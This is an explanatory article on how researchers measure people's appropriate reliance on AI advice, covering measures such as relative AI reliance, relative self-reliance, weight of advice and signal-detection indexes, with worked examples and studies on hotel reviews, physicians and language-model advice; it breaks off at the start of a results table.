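# Measuring Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice, and Using the Measures as Targets

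## How reliance on AI advice is recorded and scored

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction study it in settings where a person makes the final decision, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis or a loan officer sees a model's forecast of whether an applicant will repay. The topic grew partly out of older research on automation, where two kinds of error were already known as misuse and disuse. Researchers who study AI advice mostly use the terms over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

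A designer can learn little about over-reliance or under-reliance from a system's accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, its users may be right 70% or 90% of the time, depending on which of its suggestions they take. Researchers have therefore devised measures of what people do with advice, and some designers now build systems to improve those measures. The choice of measure matters in practice because the measures are based on different counts, and the same set of decisions can look like over-reliance by one measure and under-reliance by another.

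### Trust, belief and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Researchers usually record it with a questionnaire. Reliance is an action, so an observer can see it directly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser and turn down a particular recommendation.

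Belief here means a stated probability, such as "I think there is a 70% chance that this answer is right", so it is narrower than trust, and a researcher can check it against the facts. Beliefs are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers a person rates at 70% are right. The usual score is expected calibration error. To compute it, the researcher groups the answers by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies this score to people judging the answers of language models. People's calibration error was much larger than that of the models' own confidence, and on multiple-choice questions it came mainly from people overestimating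 the models' accuracy.

Calibration is also different from discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models' confidence in their own answers. In one of its examples, a well-calibrated model had to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, because its confidence did not distinguish valid answers from errors well enough.

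Trust in an AI and reliance on its advice are somewhat related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and intention to believe the AI were more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was moderate, at 0.425, and accounts for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. People can also rely on AI they distrust. Students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. They turned to human experts less often than to AI, even though they trusted the experts more. Such interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they show why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of decisions.

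Much of the literature has merged trust and reliance. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured trust by behaviour, counting how often people switched to the AI's prediction and how often their final prediction matched it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers still measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. Merging them hides the fact that better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In the 2020 study, people's trust tracked the model's confidence better when that confidence was displayed with each prediction, but this alone was not enough to improve the decisions.

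### The sequential design

To tell whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Researchers commonly use a sequential design, in which the person decides, sees the advice, and decides again. The first answer is called the initial decision, and a case where it differs from the advice is called a disagreement case.

The procedure comes from research on human advisers, usually traced to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Psychologists call the arrangement a judge–adviser system, in which the "judge" has to decide and the "adviser" supplies an opinion. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical laboratory version in which participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion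 of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their answers. When the answers are numerical, the natural score is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Studies of AI advice more often ask for a choice between categories, so they need measures built from counts of how often people adopt the advice or don't.

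In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), for example, 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six. They first answered each question alone, with the submit button disabled for thirty seconds to discourage guessing. They then saw the same question with the AI's choice and could change their own. The experimenters had fixed the advice to be right on four of every six questions. Experimenters often set the AI's accuracy in such studies, so any measure that depends on that accuracy also depends on their choice.

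The sequential design may also lower the reliance it is meant to record, because it asks for an initial decision before showing the advice. He and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list this request among the "cognitive forcing" techniques that other researchers have used to reduce over-reliance. Users of a product that shows its advice at once may therefore behave differently from participants in a sequential study. In the alternative, the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once, which leaves no initial decision to compare with the final one.

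### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

If the initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these combinations, which it calls the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) had already set out the same labels side by side. The last column of the table below belongs to an invented example that the rest of this section uses.

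| Initial decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 |
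| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 58 |

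Researchers who take the traditional view ignore the first column and label each case by the advice and the final decision alone. They count every row that ends in a right answer as appropriate reliance, so the share of "appropriate" cases is the same as final accuracy. Casolin and colleagues point out that this method cannot separate an effect of the advice from an outcome that would have happened without it. In the top row, the clearest example, a person who was wrong before seeing the AI's wrong answer and stayed wrong is recorded as over-reliant.

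Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to isolate the cases where the person had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. It labels only the four rows in which exactly one of those answers was right. The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Federico Cabitza and colleagues, labels all eight rows according to whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. It uses the unfamiliar term "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one.

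Ten of the 22 experiments take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty use a sequential design and four a concurrent one; these counts overlap because a paper can contain several studies. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and dropped papers that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Their counts therefore cover only research that set out to measure appropriate reliance, and understate how often other researchers use only the simpler measures.

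### The measures on 100 cases

Suppose a loan officer uses advice from an AI to predict whether each of 100 loan applications will end in repayment or default. The officer is right on 70 before seeing the advice, and the AI is right on 80. Both are right on 58 applications, only the AI on 22, only the officer on 12, and neither on 8. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they initially agree on 66 applications and disagree on 34. The officer never changes an answer that matches the AI's. When they disagree, the officer switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where the AI is right and in 3 of the 12 where it is wrong.

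| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Studies using it, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | 78/100 = 78% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 80/100 = 80% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Disagreement cases where the person adopts the advice ÷ disagreement cases | 14/34 = 41% | 8 |
| Accuracy with initial agreement | Right final decisions after agreement ÷ agreement cases | 58/66 = 88% | Not counted |
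| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions after disagreement ÷ disagreement cases | 20/34 = 59% | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases where the person was wrong, the AI right and the final decision right ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right | 11/22 = 0.50 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases where the person was right, the AI wrong and the final decision right ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9 |
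| AI-correct share of disagreements (q) | Disagreement cases where the AI is right ÷ disagreement cases | 22/34 = 65% | Not counted |

The agreement fraction is the easiest of these to misread. It is 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy, so a manager might wrongly conclude that the officer follows the AI about as often as they should. The officer had already given 66 of the 80 matching answers before seeing any advice. The equal percentages also don't show that the officer followed the AI on the right applications. The officer's final answer is wrong on 11 of the 80 applications where it matches the AI's, and on 11 of the 20 where the officer overrules the AI.

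The switch fraction leaves out the ready-made agreement and so comes closer to recording influence. It still takes no account of whether a switch was wise, since an officer who switched on 14 disagreement cases drawn at random would also score 41%. RAIR and RSR supply what is missing by splitting the disagreement cases according to who was right. With two possible answers, the measures fit together as follows:

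Switch fraction = q × RAIR + (1 − q) × (1 − RSR)

Accuracy with initial disagreement = q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR

In the example, the first line gives 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.41 and the second gives 0.32 + 0.26 = 0.59 (rounding aside). Both results depend on q, which describes the mix of cases and doesn't depend on how the officer weighs the advice. The arithmetic may not hold exactly for questions with more than two options, because the person and the AI can then disagree while both are wrong. Those cases count in the denominators of the switch fraction and of accuracy with initial disagreement, but not in those of RAIR and RSR.

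Discrimination, as shown in behaviour, is the rate of switching when the AI is right minus the rate when it is wrong, or RAIR − (1 − RSR). Someone who always switches scores zero, and so does someone who never switches. The officer scores 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, so they can evidently tell good advice from bad to some degree.

Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the AI together to score higher than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues make it their criterion for calling reliance appropriate. The advice raised the officer's score from 70% to 78%, a gain of eight cases, but the AI alone scores 80%. By that criterion, the officer's reliance is not appropriate, despite the discrimination.

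The dominance view has its own measures, which Casolin and colleagues set out as ratios of odds. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it occurs divided by the number where it does not. "Automation bias" is the odds of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by the odds of keeping the right answer despite the AI's advice. In the example this is (3/97) ÷ (9/91), or 0.31. A value above 1 would mean that, when only the person was right, they switched to the AI's wrong answer more often than they kept their own. "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" is the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by the odds of accepting the correction. In the example each outcome occurs in 11 cases, so the ratio is exactly 1, the neutral point.

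### Over-reliance and under-reliance on the same data

Thirteen of the 22 experiments report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. The definitions sound settled, but researchers divide by different totals.

| What the count is divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the AI is wrong (for over-reliance) or right (for under-reliance) | 11/20 = 55% | 11/80 = 14% |
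| Only the disagreement cases where the AI is wrong or right | 3/12 = 25% | 11/22 = 50% |
| All disagreement cases together | 3/34 = 9% | 11/34 = 32% |

In the top row, which counts all cases, the officer looks gullible, accepting more than half of the AI's mistakes and rejecting hardly any of its good advice. The middle row counts only disagreement cases, and there the officer looks stubborn, resisting three out of four wrong suggestions but also rejecting half of the right ones. A designer who read only the top row would try to make the officer more sceptical, while one who read only the middle row would try to make the officer more receptive. The bottom row, calculated with the formulas in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, also shows that rejecting good advice is the larger problem, but its percentages are not comparable with those in the other two rows.

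The reversal comes entirely from the 66 cases of initial agreement. Eight of the 11 "over-reliant" decisions in the top row come from applications that the officer and the AI both got wrong from the start. The other 58 applications, which both got right, increase the denominator for under-reliance and so lower the percentage.

The middle row leaves out the eight shared errors, which is defensible for a measure of reliance because the advice did not change the officer's answer in those cases. But the omission matters because a bank employs a human reviewer partly to catch the model's mistakes, and a shared mistake is as bad for the applicant as any other. The AI's agreement may also have stopped the officer from looking again. A sequential design cannot rule this out, because it records what the officer thought before the advice but not what a second unaided look would have produced.

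Even with the denominator settled, it is unclear what to improve. An officer who believes the AI has an 80% chance of being right on every application is calibrated over the 100 cases, but 15 points too optimistic on the disagreement cases, where the AI is right 65% of the time. Suppose the designer corrects the officer's belief about those cases. There are only two possible answers, so the officer is right in the other 35% of disagreements. An officer who can't tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong therefore does best to accept its answer every time. The officer then contributes nothing to the decisions, yet final accuracy rises from 78% to 80%. RAIR rises to 1, but RSR falls from 0.75 to 0, and over-reliance on disagreement cases rises from 25% to 100%.

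Suppose instead that the designer helps the officer tell good advice from bad. If the officer did this perfectly in the 34 disagreement cases, final accuracy would be 92%, well above the AI alone, and RAIR and RSR would both rise. Whether an interface can produce much of that improvement has to be tested. A rise in only one of the two scores doesn't prove it, because anything that makes people switch more often tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR.

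## The hotel-review experiment that introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2023 while studying whether explanations help people use AI advice well. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Five of the studies they reviewed had tested the most common kind of explanation, which highlights the parts of the input that drove the model's answer. Two found that it improved reliance, two found that it made reliance worse, and one found no effect. These studies also scored reliance in different ways and had no agreed definition of it.

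### Leaving out the cases of initial agreement

Schemmer and colleagues objected to the traditional practice of scoring reliance over all cases because it gives people credit for following advice that only confirmed what they already thought. They also saw an ethical difference between a mistake that AI advice leads a person to make and one the person would have made alone.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore asked for an initial decision and scored only the cases where the AI's advice disagreed with it. If the initial decision, the advice and the final decision all match, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, they have relied on neither. The researchers call this second case collaboration. They accept that it affects how well the person and the AI perform together, but exclude it from the measure.

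### Two scores and a separate definition

They kept two scores because they expected different things to affect them. A person who is wrong when the AI is right usually lacks some knowledge, and has to learn it from the advice and check that it makes sense. Their example is a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The AI answers "dog" and highlights part of the picture, and the child has to broaden their idea of what a dog looks like. In the cases that count towards RSR, the person already has the right answer and needs to notice that the advice is bad. An explanation could help by being obviously absurd, or hurt by making the AI look competent. So they predicted that explanations would raise RAIR, but did not predict the direction of any effect on RSR.

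They call the pair of scores the "appropriateness of reliance" and plot it as a point in a square, with the ideal at the corner where both scores equal 1. They doubt that anyone will reach that corner, partly because some of a model's errors are random, so a person can't learn to spot them.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are matters of degree, but the researchers define "appropriate reliance" itself as a yes-or-no state, with complementary performance as the threshold. They chose this threshold with performance in mind and allow that legal or ethical goals could call for a different one.

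The scores connect to the definition through simple counts. Let A be the number of cases where only the AI is right at first, and P the number where only the person is. If nobody changes an answer that the AI has confirmed, complementary performance requires both of these:

RSR × P > (1 − RAIR) × A (to beat the AI alone)

RAIR × A > (1 − RSR) × P (to beat the unaided person)

Schemmer and colleagues state the first condition, and the second follows from their definition in the same way. For the loan officer of the previous section, A is 22 and P is 12. The officer meets the second condition (11 > 3) but fails the first (9 < 11). If the person and the AI are equally accurate, A equals P and both conditions reduce to RAIR + RSR > 1. The more their accuracies differ, the further above 1 the sum generally has to be.

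### The experiment

Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that crowd workers had written. They got advice from a simple text classifier that was 86% accurate on its test data. Each participant judged 16 reviews, four from each of the classifier's possible outcomes: fakes it caught, fakes it missed, genuine reviews it passed and genuine reviews it wrongly flagged. Its advice was therefore right on half of them. This gave the researchers many responses to wrong advice to score, but it also changed which way of responding to the advice works best, as the disease-screening experiment discussed later shows.

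Participants received a general description of the AI but no figure for its accuracy, and got feedback only on two practice reviews. For each of the 16 reviews, they read the text, chose "fake" or "genuine" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's advice and could change both. They earned a base payment of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer. A control group of 100 people saw only the AI's prediction. Another 99 (after one exclusion) also saw highlighted words, marked to show in which direction and how strongly each had influenced the prediction.

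| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |

The highlighted words raised RAIR by about nine points (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.54), and the two groups' accuracy after advice did not differ significantly. However, accuracy fell by 1.56 points from the initial to the final decision in the control group and rose by 2.45 points in the explanation group, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

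Neither group met the definition of appropriate reliance. The explanation group's accuracy of 56.30% was higher than both its unaided accuracy and the AI's 50%, but Schemmer and colleagues did not count this as meeting the definition because the gain over unaided accuracy was not statistically significant.

### Did participants recognise wrong advice?

Schemmer and colleagues took the control group's relative self-reliance (RSR) of 71.87% as a sign that people could largely tell when the advice was wrong and rely on themselves. I think the relative AI reliance score offers a better comparison.

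 RAIR shows how often the same people switched when the advice was right.

In a task with two possible answers, 1 − RSR is the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the control group, this rate was 28.13%, and the rate of switching to right advice was 29.59%. The gap of about 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is roughly 3 points. Participants kept most of their right answers because they tended to keep their answers whether they were right or wrong.

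The accuracy figures are consistent with this. The control group was initially right on 55.5% of reviews and the AI on 50%, so the reviews that only the participant got right outnumbered those that only the AI got right by 5.5% of the total. If someone switches to the AI's answer in 29% of disagreement cases, regardless of who is right, their accuracy should fall by 29% of that margin, or 1.6 percentage points, which is close to the group's actual drop of 1.56 points.

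### Separating ability from willingness

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to switch at all. The theory grew out of work on detecting signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists later applied it to problems such as memory. A person who claims to recognise every word on a list will identify all the words they have seen before, but that isn't evidence that they remember them. To judge their memory, a researcher also needs to know how often they claim to recognise new words.

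Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who have to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on that work to analyse how people take advice when they disagree with the AI. In their analysis, the "signal" is the AI being right, and the person responds to it by switching to the AI's answer. The hit rate is the share of right advice the person adopts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they adopt. With two possible answers, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

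The theory assumes that each piece of contrary advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the impressions vary, and those for right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The person switches whenever the impression passes some threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

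d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive criterion c means the person is reluctant to switch, and a negative c means they are eager to switch.

For the control group, z is −0.54 for the hit rate and −0.58 for the false-alarm rate, so d′ is about 0.04 and c is about 0.56. For the explanation group, the z values are −0.28 and −0.51, so d′ is about 0.23 and c is about 0.40. Under the theory's assumptions, a person comparing one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one 51% of the time with the control group's d′ and 56% of the time with the explanation group's. Participants who saw highlighted words were thus slightly better at telling right advice from wrong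 and somewhat more willing to switch.

A simpler index, RAIR + RSR − 1, does not assume bell curves. It equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, the difference that the previous section called discrimination as shown in behaviour. It is about 0.01 for the control group and 0.08 for the explanation group.

The index and d′ can rank people differently. Someone who adopts 20% of right advice and 3% of wrong advice has an index of 0.17, below the loan officer's 0.25, but a d′ of 1.04, above the officer's 0.67. This cautious person is better at telling right advice from wrong but makes less use of that ability. The index describes behaviour at the person's actual threshold, while d′ estimates the underlying ability. That estimate depends on the assumed curves, which nobody can check from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006), in *Measures of sensitivity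 based on a single hit rate and false alarm*, compare how accurate and robust several indexes are in this situation.

All these values for the hotel reviews are rough because they come from group averages. Combining people who switch readily with people who rarely switch tends to pull d′ towards zero. The averages also don't reproduce the explanation group's gain. If its members were initially right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, their average RAIR and RSR imply an improvement of less than one point, but the reported improvement was 2.45 points. The group may have distinguished correct from incorrect advice better than its averages suggest, or some members may have corrected wrong answers that the AI had agreed with.

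Calculating d′ for each person would be difficult because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. With 16 reviews, a typical participant has only about four cases for RAIR and four for RSR, so many will have switched in none or all of them. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared two remedies in simulations. The less biased one adds 0.5 to every count, which turns 0 switches out of 4 into 0.5 out of 5, or 10%, but it always underestimated d′ somewhat. A participant may also have no eligible cases for RAIR or RSR. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reports each measure only for people with at least one eligible case.

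### Did the highlighted words help?

Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly. But the experiment measured the change in RSR too imprecisely to support this argument well. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 4 points on the difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. A fall of nine points would have cancelled the gain in RAIR. The team had also seen early signs of a lower RSR in a smaller pretest.

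The change in accuracy is better evidence. Participants were right slightly more often than the AI, so switching more often at random would have lowered their accuracy, yet the explanation group's accuracy rose. However, 1.65 points of the four-point difference between the groups' changes come from the explanation group's lower starting score. The highlighted words probably improved discrimination a little on this task, but people do barely better than chance on it, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. Raees and Papangelis list explanations of this type among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance.

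### Trust and self-confidence

The researchers also fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, to test whether the explanations had their effect by changing trust or confidence. Trust did not account for the effect, averaging 4.45 out of 7 in the control group and 4.40 in the explanation group.

Participants who trusted the AI more nevertheless had higher RAIR and lower RSR (p < 0.01 for both). In signal detection terms, this looks like a difference in criterion, because trusting participants switched more readily whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants answered the trust questionnaire after the reviews, and the experiment didn't manipulate trust, so we can't conclude from the model that trust caused the switching. If it did, a designer who raised trust would increase RAIR but lower RSR, and would need another way to improve discrimination.

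The results on self-confidence are less certain. According to the paper's text and model, participants' confidence rose more when the advice came with explanations, and larger rises were associated with higher RAIR but not with RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations increased RAIR partly by raising confidence. However, the model's link from confidence to RAIR and its direct link from explanations to RAIR are both significant only at the 10% level. The paper's table of averages also shows the reverse pattern, with confidence rising by 0.19 in the control group and 0.06 in the explanation group. The sign of the reported test statistic agrees with the text, so the two table entries may have been swapped.

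### The pair of scores in later studies

Researchers still use the measures despite the doubts about this experiment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, uses both scores to study how class imbalance affects reliance.

The two measures can show how reliance varies with people's judgement of the AI's evidence. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. When they found at least one citation supportive, they adopted 77% of the right answers they had missed, but abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the model was wrong. When they found none supportive,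 they adopted only 34% of the right answers they had missed, and abandoned their own right answer in 2 of the 25 cases where the model was wrong.

Berger and colleagues provide a broader comparison from ten datasets, including medical images, deepfakes and another set of hotel-review judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The values in the table below were calculated by applying the formulas to the published averages. Those for the physicians are approximate because their questions had more than two possible answers.

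| Decisions | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 30% | 72% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Physicians, all answers (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Physicians, no citation judged supportive | 34% | 92% | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
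| Physicians, a citation judged supportive | 77% | 35% | 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.56 |

RSR alone would rank the hotel-review control group (72%) above the physicians (65%), although the control group switched almost at random and the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Judged by RAIR alone, the physicians would look best when they saw a supportive citation, which is also when they gave up most of their right answers. People can score 1 on either measure without telling good advice from bad, since always ignoring the AI gives an RSR of 1 and always following it gives a RAIR of 1.

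Comparing the two scores shows whether one improved at the expense of the other. The physicians' results differ mainly in the criterion, which falls from 0.91 to −0.56 when a citation seems supportive. Their sensitivity also appears to fall, but the RSR figures are based on only 23 and 25 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations' apparent support. Liu found a similar trade-off across participants in data on judgements about art, where those who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

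Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not determine which criterion a person should use for accepting advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and derives the best criterion from how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Berger and colleagues' hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at judging it.

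## Interventions on language-model advice and how different scores rank them

Designers usually have several ways to help people use AI advice well, and RAIR and RSR may rank different ones highest. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) met this problem in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* when they tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from a language model. They kept both scores and added a single figure, the appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice.

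### Three changes to the same advice

The researchers recruited 400 crowd workers in the United States and excluded three who failed attention checks, which left 98 to 100 people in each of four groups. Everyone answered two five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. The logic questions required no knowledge of law. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice that GPT-4o had written beforehand, and answered again. Both the first and second answers could earn a bonus.

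Chance decided which advice a participant saw. On the logic questions it was equally likely to be right or wrong, and on the jars it came at one of five levels, from very low to very high. The results therefore say nothing about how accurate GPT-4o is on such questions. The four groups saw the advice in these forms:

- The control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation supporting it.
- The disclaimer group saw the same text followed by a fixed sentence. It told them to verify the information, because the model might not know their full context.
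- The highlighting group saw the same text with some words in red ("uncertain") or pink ("slightly uncertain"). The colours marked words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote, below about 37% for red and 61% for pink. Participants learned what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen the words. A model can be unsure how to phrase a true statement, so a red word isn't necessarily a doubtful claim.
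- The implicit-answer group saw an argument for one option that never named it. For the jars, they saw the calculation without its last step and had to do the final division themselves.

### Scoring right-or-wrong answers and estimates

Bo and colleagues scored only cases where the person and the model disagreed. On the logic questions, their score for following right advice, which they call relative LLM reliance, is the same as RAIR. Their RSR is broader than the original because it also counts cases where the person and the model gave different wrong answers. Someone who sticks with wrong option B when the model recommends wrong option D gets credit for self-reliance, and someone who switches from B to D is counted as over-relying. The researchers prefer people to keep thinking for themselves when the advice can't help, since they may learn something. But participants started with a wrong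 answer 64% of the time, so cases with two different wrong answers must be common, and RSR can rise without anyone getting more questions right.

Estimates need a different rule because advice can be wrong and still bring a person closer to the truth. Suppose someone guesses that a jar of 403 chickpeas holds 800, sees the model's estimate of 544 and adopts it. The advice is wrong, even allowing the 10% margin that earned participants a bonus, so adopting it would be over-reliance under the rule for logic questions. But the person's error has fallen from 397 to 141, so Bo and colleagues count the change as good reliance on the AI. They would count keeping the guess of 800 as under-reliance, whereas the rule for logic questions would count it as good self-reliance. For someone who had first guessed 420, adopting the same advice would increase the error from 17 to 141.

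The graded rule could be useful well beyond the chickpea-jar task. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. The rule can handle partly correct advice if people agree on how to tell which of two answers is better.

### Weight of advice

With numbers, a person can also move part of the way towards the advice. Bo and colleagues record this with the weight of advice, the score from research on human advisers, which Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

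Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who keeps their first answer and 1 for someone who adopts the advice. A value above 1 means they went past the advice, and a negative value means they moved away from it. Some versions of the formula use absolute distances, which don't show the direction of the change. If someone guesses 100, is advised 200 and then answers 70, the signed weight is −0.3 but the absolute one is 0.3.

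The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer, because the denominator is then small. In one of Bo and colleagues' examples, the answer changes from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. They excluded weights above 5 or below −5 from their analysis of the weights.

The way the weight on advice is calculated can change how advisers rank. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The researchers left out cases where the forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, and limited the weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight across participants was lowest for the enterprise AI, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The researchers also fitted a single weight for each adviser to all the rounds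 together, which gives more influence to rounds where the forecast and the advice were far apart. With this method, the enterprise AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for each of the others.

Weight of advice also does not distinguish a good move from a bad one. To calculate RAIR and RSR from the estimates, Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds for how far a person must move toward the advice to count as relying on the AI. Reliance occurred in 79.7% of trials when the weight had to exceed 0.01, 60.7% when it had to exceed 0.5 (half the distance), and 32.7% when it had to exceed 0.99 (near-complete adoption). They left out trials where the first guess was already close to the advice.

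Whether an act counts as good reliance or under-reliance can depend on the threshold. If the person who guessed 800 moves only to 700, a weight of 0.39, they have relied on helpful advice at the lowest threshold but under-relied at the middle one. Adopting part of the advice is also sometimes better than adopting or ignoring all of it. Someone who first guesses 300 and sees 544 would get the exact answer with a weight of 0.42, while adopting the advice in full would make their estimate worse than their first guess.

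### Results for each group

Across all four groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had finished with the right answer whenever their first answer or the model's was right. Their estimates did not improve, with an average error of 45.7% of the true count before the advice and 47.0% after it. The error would have been 29.0% if they had always used the closer of their own estimate and the model's. No intervention changed accuracy significantly on either task.

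In the table below, an asterisk marks a difference from the control group that Bo and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the index of discrimination used for the hotel reviews.

| Task | Group | RAIR | RSR | Ratio | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
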